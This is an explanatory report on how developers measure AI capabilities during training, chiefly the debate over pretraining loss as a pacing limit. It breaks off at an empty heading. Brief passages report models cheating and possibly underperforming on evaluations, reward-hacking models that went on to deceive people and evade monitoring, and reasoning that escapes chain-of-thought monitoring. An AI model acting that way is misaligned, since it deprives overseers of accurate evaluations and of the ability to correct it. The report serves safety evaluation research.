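# Measuring the capabilities of AI models in training: why developers lack reliable tools

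## What it means to measure a model's capability

Measuring a model's capability means trying to establish what it can do. Most of the models measured are large language models, neural networks that read and produce text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also run them as agents, giving them tools like a web browser or a code editor and leaving them to work through a task. Several developers have published safety frameworks listing abilities they would consider intolerably risky without extra safeguards, such as being able to help someone with basic technical training build a biological weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an association of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, explains that tests for those abilities inform decisions about safeguards and further development.

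A model acquires its abilities through training; developers do not program them in one by one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *Declare and Justify* that developers therefore do not know what a system will be able to do until they test it, "and sometimes not even then".

### How a model comes about, and what its developer can measure

Training a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time, has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats this stage as the source of a model's intelligence and most other techniques as ways of harnessing it. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may not answer a question in the ordinary way. Post-training turns the base model into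 an assistant or agent, chiefly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things, during this stage.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in the run. Staff can load and test a checkpoint while training continues. "The model in training" is therefore a series of models, and each test result applies to one of them.

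Before a training run starts, the developer knows how much compute (computing power) it plans to use and has the results of smaller runs. It can fit a scaling law to those results, which is a formula that relates loss or another measure to model size, data and compute. Outsiders see little of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able to follow.

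During a training run, developers mainly track pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts each token, on average, in text it has not seen. Lower loss means better prediction. Measuring it takes little compute and can be done almost continuously. Developers can also compute it on scientific or technical text alone, which, according to the Frontier Model Forum, gives a quantitative measure before ordinary benchmarks are of much use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An early checkpoint may score badly on one simply because it has not yet had the fine-tuning (a short period of extra training on examples) it needs to respond properly.

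Benchmarks become more useful later in training, but they become less informative as models approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and its GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the realistic maximum at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Agent tasks give a model tools and a goal, such as fixing a bug in real software, and require it to take many steps on its own. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation nonprofit METR, timed human experts on a collection of tasks and proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that a model completes half the time.

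The most expensive methods involve people. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model for dangerous behaviour. In a human uplift study, the developer gives novices a task, such as a simulated laboratory procedure, lets only some of them use the model, and compares the two groups' success rates. The Forum considers both methods better evidence of real risk than automated tests, but they take much longer.

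### Capability and performance

All of these tests record performance, which is what a model did in a given test under given conditions. Capability is what the model can do with the best available prompting, tools, computing time and further training. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from the speaker's use of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case where performance can understate capability. False-belief tests probe whether someone grasps that another person believes something untrue. A base model may be unable to reply in the format such a test requires, but the probabilities it assigns to the possible completions may still show the relevant competence.

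Good performance can also mislead. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, partly by treating a sentence as implied whenever all its words occurred in the premise. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses BERT as part of a broader criticism that people too often treat a benchmark result as enough to prove or disprove competence.

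It is harder to say whether a model can do a task when it fails on the first prompt, succeeds on the hundredth, and succeeds every time after brief fine-tuning.

How to interpret a success on the hundredth prompt depends partly on whether the tester repeated one prompt or wrote a hundred different ones. If the tester repeated one prompt, the model's success rate is probably near 1%. At exactly 1%, a tester who stopped after ten tries would have a 90% chance of seeing only failures (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and one who stopped after a hundred would still have a 37% chance. A 1% success rate is useless for medical advice but might be enough for breaking into a computer system, because an attacker can see which attempt worked and discard the rest. If the tester instead wrote a hundred different prompts and the last one works every time, the earlier failures reflect the tester's prompts more than the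 model's limits.

Whether such a model has the capability depends on the definition. Some definitions use only behaviour. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. One failure is therefore not enough to judge by, since it might come from ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answers. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let m(q, p) be the model's score on question q under prompt p. The capability is present if the average over questions and prompts, E[m(q, p)], is significantly above a baseline τ and remains so under small changes of wording. A model with one working prompt in a hundred would probably not meet this definition. The paper would call its capability latent, because prompting can bring it out, whereas an absent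 capability would need explicit training.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the probability of success on each task. It treats success rates below a bound ε, barely above zero, as statistical impossibility and rates above a higher bound δ as reliable success. A 1% success rate would normally fall between the two, in a region of high variance that the paper describes as the frontier of the model's learning. This seems the most natural description of the repeated-prompt version of the case, and it has the advantage of not requiring a yes-or-no answer.

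A model's average behaviour can understate its capability, because the model may refuse to do something it could do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account that handles this case, on which a system has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Saying that a model "tried" to add two numbers need not imply that it has a will. It can mean that adding is the explanation that best predicts its outputs. For example, if a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34 and is in fact adding, it should answer 58 when 34 is changed to 35, and still answer 57 when asked for "the sum of" the original numbers. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything would fail the first check, so its correct answer would not be evidence that it can add. On this account, training a model to refuse harmful requests usually leaves the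 capability unchanged and changes how often the model "tries". Even if only the hundredth prompt gets the model to succeed, that success is evidence of the capability, as long as it can be repeated.

Other writers look for the capability inside the model. *Representation in large language models* takes competence to be the internal rules and states that explain a capacity, and holds that the same outward behaviour could come from different ones. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having it. Testers will often be unable to meet this standard for a large model with unfamiliar quirks.

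Fine-tuning complicates the case because the fine-tuned model is, strictly speaking, a different model. But if very little training was enough, the original model was probably already close to having the ability. In *Intelligence Testing*, an interview from around 2023 with two Anthropic researchers, Bowman and Schiefer describe how both too much and too little fine-tuning can mislead. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of sample phishing emails may just reproduce the template, but one trained on a handful may do poorly even if it could have picked up the ability.

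A definition of capability that allows "further training" needs a limit on the amount of training, because with enough of it a model can learn nearly any behaviour. A claim that a model lacks a capability is therefore incomplete unless evaluators state how much effort they put into looking for it. How much effort is enough depends on the risk. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart argue, it may be enough for evaluators to have better access to the model than its malicious users will. For harm that a model might cause on its own, evaluators need to get close to the true limit of what it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart find no clear way to justify a claim to have done so.

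### What a reliable tool would have to do

A reliable tool would have to meet four requirements. First, its results must arrive in time for the decision they are meant to inform. Loss does this well, but a human uplift study does it poorly because it needs a finished model, recruited participants and weeks of work. Second, the tool must track the ability it is meant to measure. BERT's shortcut shows that a respectable test can fail to do this.

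A capability measurement must not be distorted by weak testing or by a model's deception. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before release, it used an automated review of the model's written reasoning to look for deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that such underperformance was unlikely and that the same review caught many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions from METR, which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. An evaluator without access to the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers would have had less evidence for judging whether the results were reliable.

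Finally, the numbers must be comparable across models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An interval that wide can hardly separate one strong model from the next. METR's test suite had few very long tasks, and the model had nearly exhausted it. METR has since added longer tasks, but in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still described the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

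Bowman used similar criteria in the 2023 interview, saying he knew of no test that was unsaturated (still hard enough that the best models don't all score near the top), correlated with usefulness, and comparable across laboratories.

### The argument in seven premises

The claim that developers lack reliable tools means that no existing instrument or combination of instruments meets all four requirements. It rests on seven premises, which are worth stating separately so that a critic can challenge each one, as Barnett and Thiergart do with the assumptions behind safety testing.

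1. Loss does not fix which abilities appear. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning.
2. Apparent jumps in ability are not only products of scoring. An emergent ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and extrapolation from the smaller ones would have missed it. An all-or-nothing scoring rule can manufacture such a jump out of steady improvement. The premise is that some jumps survive a finer rule.
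3. Forecasts from smaller runs are undependable. Barnett and Thiergart quote a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that predicting a model's abilities before training it is "like a fun guessing game".
4. A score is not the ability it is named for. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on ordering problems whose size can grow while the logic stays the same. Better scores could reflect success over a wider range without competence across the whole family.
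5. General ability has no agreed scale. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another. It does not follow that ten points near the bottom of a test represent the same gain as ten points near the top.
6. Results depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best, and on the model's own conduct. When the interviewer asked how confident one could be that an ability was missing after a long and fruitless search for it, Bowman replied: "Not very."
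7. Scores do not carry over simply to real work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, a task that calls for judgment, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The premises about loss, jumps and forecasts concern what a developer can know before a model exists, while the others concern testing an existing model. The premises are fairly independent. If every apparent jump came from the scoring method, forecasting would look more promising, but it would still be unclear whether a coding benchmark measures engineering skill. The premise about elicitation probably has the widest effect, because an ability that testers failed to bring out will also be missing from any index or forecast that uses their results.

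### The case for existing measures

Developers can plan very expensive training runs that produce better models because pretraining loss falls regularly enough with scale to be predicted from a curve fitted to cheaper runs. Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit on AI development, but still calls it an "excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Pachocki goes further and wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards partly on it.

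Benchmarks also agree with one another more than their individual faults would suggest, as models that do well on one tend to do well on others. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern in one of its methods, which first predicts a common factor behind many benchmark results and then uses it to forecast how a model will do as an agent. The research group Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single index with stated uncertainty, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with a range of about 152 to 158. Epoch found that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October of that year. These accelerations differ greatly in size, but they appeared in two separate measures within six months of each other.

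Many decisions also need only a comparison. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than one the developer has already judged safe to release, the Frontier Model Forum considers that reasonable evidence of acceptable risk, and the developer doesn't need to know what either model could do at its limit. This works well for models less capable than the leading ones, if both models are tested equally carefully. It doesn't help with a model that scores higher than all earlier ones, which is the model a developer most needs to understand.

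Loss falls regularly, but it has a similar limit as a measure of capability. According to the summary by Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Pachocki concedes in his essay that loss is hard to compare across laboratories, is far removed from tests that anyone could act on, doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, and has an unknown floor. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed dataset from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted lines to these results and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. Those figures measure how well the models predict OpenAI's code, so the developer still has to find out by other means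 which new abilities came with the faster fall.

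## Prediction loss as a measure of intelligence

Log-perplexity has the most exact definition of any measurement a developer takes during training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The developer gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. The developer repeats this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. For a text of N tokens, the formula is

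L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading all the tokens before it. Researchers also call L the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, so anyone who has one number can work out the other.

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their average is 1.386, so the perplexity is e^1.386, or 4. This means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Because the formula averages logarithms, a single very low probability can raise the perplexity sharply. If the model had given the third token a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity would be 20, and if it had given that token a probability of zero, the perplexity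 would be infinite.

### Prediction, compression and intelligence

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the best possible code uses about log₂(1/p) bits for an event with probability p, so the three tokens in the example would take 1, 2 and 3 bits. If a sender and a receiver run identical copies of the model, both copies produce the same probabilities for the next token at each step, and the sender only has to transmit enough bits to identify the token that came next. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, gets within about two bits of the ideal total for a whole message. The loss is the length of the compressed text per token, which in the example is six bits over three tokens, or 2 bits per token (1.386 in natural-logarithm units, called nats).

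Conversely, a compressor that stores a passage in k bits behaves as if it had given the passage a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, so a good compressor is implicitly a good predictor.

Pachocki bases the case for perplexity on this equivalence, and describes pretraining as training a compressor on a very large body of data. The argument from compression to intelligence is roughly that a model can at first lower its loss by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. After that, much of the remaining loss comes from tokens that depend on the content of the text, such as the product at the end of a multiplication or the next line of a proof. The model can't predict these well without working out what the author worked out, so lowering the loss further should require something like understanding.

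The problem with this argument is that loss is an average. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a hard piece of reasoning, and a new model raises the probability it gives to those tokens from 0.1% to 90%. That would be a large gain in ability, but it would lower the average loss by only about 0.007. Slightly better guesses about indentation and variable names could easily lower it by more. The same fall in loss can therefore reflect different changes in what a model can do. No one knows how to calculate what loss a model must reach before it can do, say, original research in neuroscience, either.

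A model can have lower loss than another and still answer fewer questions correctly. For example, on a set of questions with two possible answers each, one model might always give the right answer a probability of 60%. Its preferred answer is then always right, and its average loss is 0.51. Another model might give the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions out of ten and 10% on the tenth. It gets one question in ten wrong, but its average loss is only 0.24, because its confidence on the nine lowers the average more than its mistake on the tenth raises it.

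*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković et al., 2026) proves a related result about transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Under certain technical conditions, if a transformer predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it predicts wrongly despite very low perplexity. The proof relies on the fact that changing one token in a long enough text hardly changes the model's predictions. A model that copies a long string of digits perfectly can therefore miss a single altered digit in a near-identical string. If it gives that digit a probability of 1/1,000 and the string has 10,000 digits, the error adds only 0.0007 to the average loss. The theorem does not show how often such sequences occur in ordinary text, so it is a reason not to treat low perplexity as proof of correctness, but a fairly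 weak reason to distrust perplexity as a general guide.

### OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published loss figures, measured on OpenAI's own code, of a kind that AI companies normally keep private. The German report *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) gives GPT-3.5's log-perplexity as about 0.99 and notes that Pachocki associates that level with fluent conversation and the first ChatGPT. GPT-4 reached about 0.91, and OpenAI's models began to do research mathematics at about 0.76. These figures correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

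Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so a model in that range would, on average, be about as uncertain about each token of OpenAI's code as about a coin toss. Pachocki attaches no special meaning to that value and bases the range on extrapolation from recent progress. Pachocki writes "I don't know" about what the new capabilities will be, and adds that developers may not be testing for them today. A developer could therefore use the curve to anticipate new capabilities, but not to choose which tests to run.

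The warning depends on abilities having appeared in the past as loss fell. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a response from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on the scale. OpenAI could only observe afterwards that 0.76 corresponded to research mathematics.

A bigger problem, which Mowshowitz points out, is that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. The period as a whole is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's claim that progress on compression is the main way surprising new capabilities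 emerge. It fits better with Raschka's weaker claim that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. On that view, a low loss increases how much later training can achieve, but doesn't determine how much of it a developer has achieved so far.

Pachocki concedes several limits of the measure, including that nobody knows its floor. Some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable even in principle. If p is the true distribution of the text and q is the model's, the expected loss is

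H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of the text, is the loss a perfect predictor would still have. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from the model's imperfect predictions, and only this part can shrink. Developers observe the sum of the two. If the entropy of OpenAI's code were 0.60, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the reducible error. If the entropy were 0.30, the same fall would remove about an eighth. Equal drops in loss may therefore be very unequal steps towards perfect prediction, and how either relates to ability is a separate question.

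OpenAI's curve also bends sharply. The fit by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, which leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, places the bend in February 2026. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes between four and five months at the rate since then but would take almost three years at the earlier rate, so it matters a good deal whether the new rate lasts.

One explanation is that AI has started to speed up AI research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then caught up quickly using computing power it already had. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not claim to know that this explanation is true, but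 treats it as the default. If it is right, the recent slope reflects a one-time catch-up and is a poor basis for extrapolation. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would at least separate the effect of using more compute from the effect of better methods.

Part of the curve's shape may also be a measurement artifact, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small.

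### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants AI companies to use perplexity for pacing, which means deliberately holding back development until safety work has caught up. Developers would agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and on a concrete milestone to reach before exceeding it. Further limits would follow. Pachocki also asks that, by the time anyone first uses a model in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, developers agree on how to evaluate such models and how to challenge the safety arguments made for them. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a week later, Altman and Brockman called on AI labs to agree on limits of this general kind, with safeguards required before each step up.

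Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI reads a reasoning model's written steps, its chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions, and avoids training on their content so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in them. This works only for thinking that the model does in writing. Pachocki wrote in the essay *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that improved pretraining has made models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all", and lists this as one of several reasons why OpenAI can rely on the method less and less.

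That observation may be a better argument for watching loss than the general link between compression and intelligence. If lower loss goes with more ability that never shows up in written reasoning, loss tracks ability that the main monitoring method misses. A limit on how low loss may fall would restrain that ability in particular. *An Alien Mind* contains no measurements to support the observation, though, so an outsider can't tell how much unwritten ability comes with a given fall in loss.

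Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of Pachocki's proposal to limit loss, would rather limit compute. A compute limit is simple to state, but developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz considers perplexity "directionally much better" because it falls when methods improve, even if compute stays the same. A disclosure by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, gives some evidence of this weakness in compute limits. He said in December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations each, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A limit of 10²⁶ operations per training run would have allowed all of those models.

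Stein-Perlman's deeper objection, which applies to any limit on what a trained model can do, is that researchers keep discovering better algorithms while the limit holds. When the limit ends, or when someone outside the agreement steals those algorithms, the accumulated progress takes effect all at once. Lorica notes Anthropic's similar concern that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

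### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan wants any pacing measure to help prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, from happening without human oversight. According to 机器之心, the curve begins with the first Claude model in 2023 and ends with three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic has not released. The November model has a much lower loss than the models before it and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's own capability index, a combined benchmark score. In that case loss and measured ability improved together, as Pachocki would expect.

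They do not always do so. Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not register what a model learns in reinforcement learning. The comparison that best supports it uses OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's index scores for the same models:

| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
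| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 the loss fell fourteen times as much and the index rose by only 10. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's own models show the same pattern. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary in Japanese, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses and index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

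This is strong evidence against treating loss as a measure of what a finished model can do, but much weaker evidence against using it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, which is the use Kaplan endorses. OpenAI trained every model in the table except GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 to reason at length before answering, and of those two, the one with the lower loss scores higher. Two models are too few to settle anything, but the comparison is consistent with Pachocki's remark about ability without written reasoning. The index scores of o1 and o3 include what those models can do with long written reasoning, which the base model's next-token prediction loss can't measure.

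Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game a limit on loss. As oaoage explains, they could shift the figure by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation. Evaluators usually worry that developers will make a model look better than it is, but a loss limit would give developers a reason to make it look worse, which is easy. For example, a developer could multiply every probability by 0.9 and spread the remaining 10% thinly over meaningless tokens. The most likely token would almost always stay the same, so the model would give much the same answers, but its loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105, which is more than the difference between 0.76 and 0.68.

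An auditor who saw the probabilities would notice the meaningless tokens in a trick that crude and could correct for them. Subtler tricks might go undetected, such as leaving a certain type of code out of pretraining and adding it later. In a comment on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Stein-Perlman thinks it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities a developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but considers pretraining perplexity harder to game than most of the plausible alternatives. That seems right for developers acting in good faith, since pretraining is designed to reduce a model's loss and the loss is therefore unlikely to rise by accident. Benchmark scores can rise without anyone intending to cheat, because questions similar to those in the benchmark get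 into the training data.

The third objection is that a limit on loss would give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could still improve their models. Kaplan considers this the more dangerous direction. During reinforcement learning, a model can sometimes get the reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a commentary on Kaplan's essay, cites research that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, including in situations that their training had not covered. A limit on loss alone could therefore leave developers with models that have less raw ability from pretraining but more of the kind of training that produced this behaviour.

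This objection is weaker if a loss limit would be used alongside other measures. Pachocki wrote of "other measurements" from the start, and several people at OpenAI responded to early criticism by saying that the essay was not a specific proposal. Kaplan would combine several measures, and Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others. According to oaoage, the measures cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. All three are more closely related than loss to the dangers a limit should prevent, but they are harder to measure. For instance, testing a model's ability to evade monitoring requires getting it to fully demonstrate a skill it may have reason to hide, whereas computing a loss only requires running the model over a text.

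### Comparing loss between laboratories

A shared limit needs a measure that is comparable across companies, and loss per token is not, because each developer uses its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 60 nats. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 25 tokens, its loss is 60/25 = 2.4 per token. If the second model's tokenizer splits it into 30, its loss is 60/30 = 2.0. The corresponding perplexities are 11.0 and 7.4, so the second model looks far better even though its predictions are no better.

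Dividing the total loss by something that does not depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters or bytes, fixes this. If the passage has 120 characters, both models have a loss of 0.5 nats per character. Researchers often convert this to bits per byte. The total loss of 60 nats is about 86.6 bits, so if each character is one byte, both models have a loss of 0.72 bits per byte.

The problem has already come up in the debate over common limits. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which gives Anthropic's models lower perplexity per token. A common limit that ignored this difference would stop Anthropic sooner than OpenAI. Boaz Barak and others at OpenAI replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and they are right about the arithmetic. But Davidmanheim objects more to the politics, arguing that a company seeking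 a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

Tokenizers can also distort comparisons within one company. Mowshowitz relays a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens for the same text and so a higher loss per token. If it split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss for a model no better than GPT-4 would have risen from 0.91 to about 0.96. GPT-4o's actual loss of 0.904 would then be a real improvement, and the curve would look flat partly because the tokenizer had changed. Whether this happened depends on how OpenAI calculated the figures.

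Choosing a common text is harder than choosing a common unit. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, and Anthropic also uses its own data. Competitors have little reason to exchange this data. Public text is hard to use instead, because one company's models may have been trained on it while another's have not, and models predict memorised text extremely well. A neutral body could collect new text after all the models had finished training, but it would have to do so again for each new generation.

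*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan as saying that, for now, only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Even comparing shapes needs some care, because a slope in nats per token changes with the tokenizer, just as the loss does. OpenAI's recent slope of 0.156 a year would become 0.13 if its tokenizer produced 30 tokens for every 25 it produces now. The ratio between two slopes on the same curve doesn't have this problem, so OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration would still be sevenfold under any tokenizer, as long as the company used the same one throughout.

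### How much ability grows at a fixed loss

Kaplan's examples establish that ability can rise while loss stays the same, but they don't say how fast this usually happens. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the rate using open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download them. Anyone with enough computing power can measure the loss of such a model independently. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to about 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and fitted the equation

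index = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date)

Ivanov used Epoch AI's index and adjusted the log-perplexities so that they don't depend on the tokenizer. Loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation in the models' scores (R² = 0.90). The value of c, the annual rise in the index among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by about 13.3 points a year over the same period, so ability at a fixed loss grew about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%).

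This result partly supports both Pachocki and Kaplan. Loss clearly carries a lot of information about these models, since falling loss can account for roughly half of the frontier's growth. But a developer who knew only the loss would miss the other half, and the error would grow every year. A model released in mid-2026 would score about 10 points higher than a model with the same loss from the beginning of 2025. That is as large as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's index, if a point is worth about the same on both indexes.

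Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. This assumes that the result carries over to the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain. There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. The developers of the 19 models were free to improve pretraining as well as everything else. Under a limit, the same people and computing power would go into post-training and into letting models reason for longer, so ability at a fixed loss would probably grow faster than 6.9 points a year. OpenAI's history suggests that this is possible. Between the releases of GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, ability rose 22 points with almost no change in loss. However, reasoning models first appeared in that period, and the gain may not be repeatable.

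Ivanov's data also bear on the complaint that OpenAI's chart measures loss only on code. Developers have been training recent models on more code, so the recent fall in loss might reflect a change in training data rather than a general improvement in prediction. Ivanov measured every model on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), each made up of three datasets written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the 52% figure hardly changed between mixtures. This makes it less likely that the choice of code explains much of OpenAI's curve. However, the correlations were sometimes weaker for individual datasets, and OpenAI's chart relies on a single small dataset from one company's codebase.

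## Whether sudden new abilities are real or produced by the scoring

If abilities grew as steadily as loss falls, a developer could test successive checkpoints, see a dangerous ability developing, and prepare for it. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether some abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because of how benchmarks award points.

### What "emergent" means

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines emergent abilities as those that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict them. The paper measures size mainly by training compute. On a typical graph of an emergent ability, performance stays at the level of guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rises.

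On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example in its prompt, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was to blame. Google later got above-chance results from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model of the same general design, trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. The researchers' explanation was therefore wrong, and so was any forecast that the flat scores would continue as models grew.

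The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored above chance on 14 tasks where neither GPT-3 nor a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model had. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

People use the word "emergence" for at least three things: a sharp rise in performance over a small increase in scale, a new ability that forecasters did not expect, and a change in the internal method by which a model solves a task. One can happen without the others. Water boils at a sharp threshold, for example, but anyone who knows the boiling point can predict it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that changes in behaviour and changes inside a model need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt. Most of the dispute has been about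 sharp rises in performance, although developers planning safeguards should care most about abilities that forecasters did not expect.

### The argument that scoring creates the jumps

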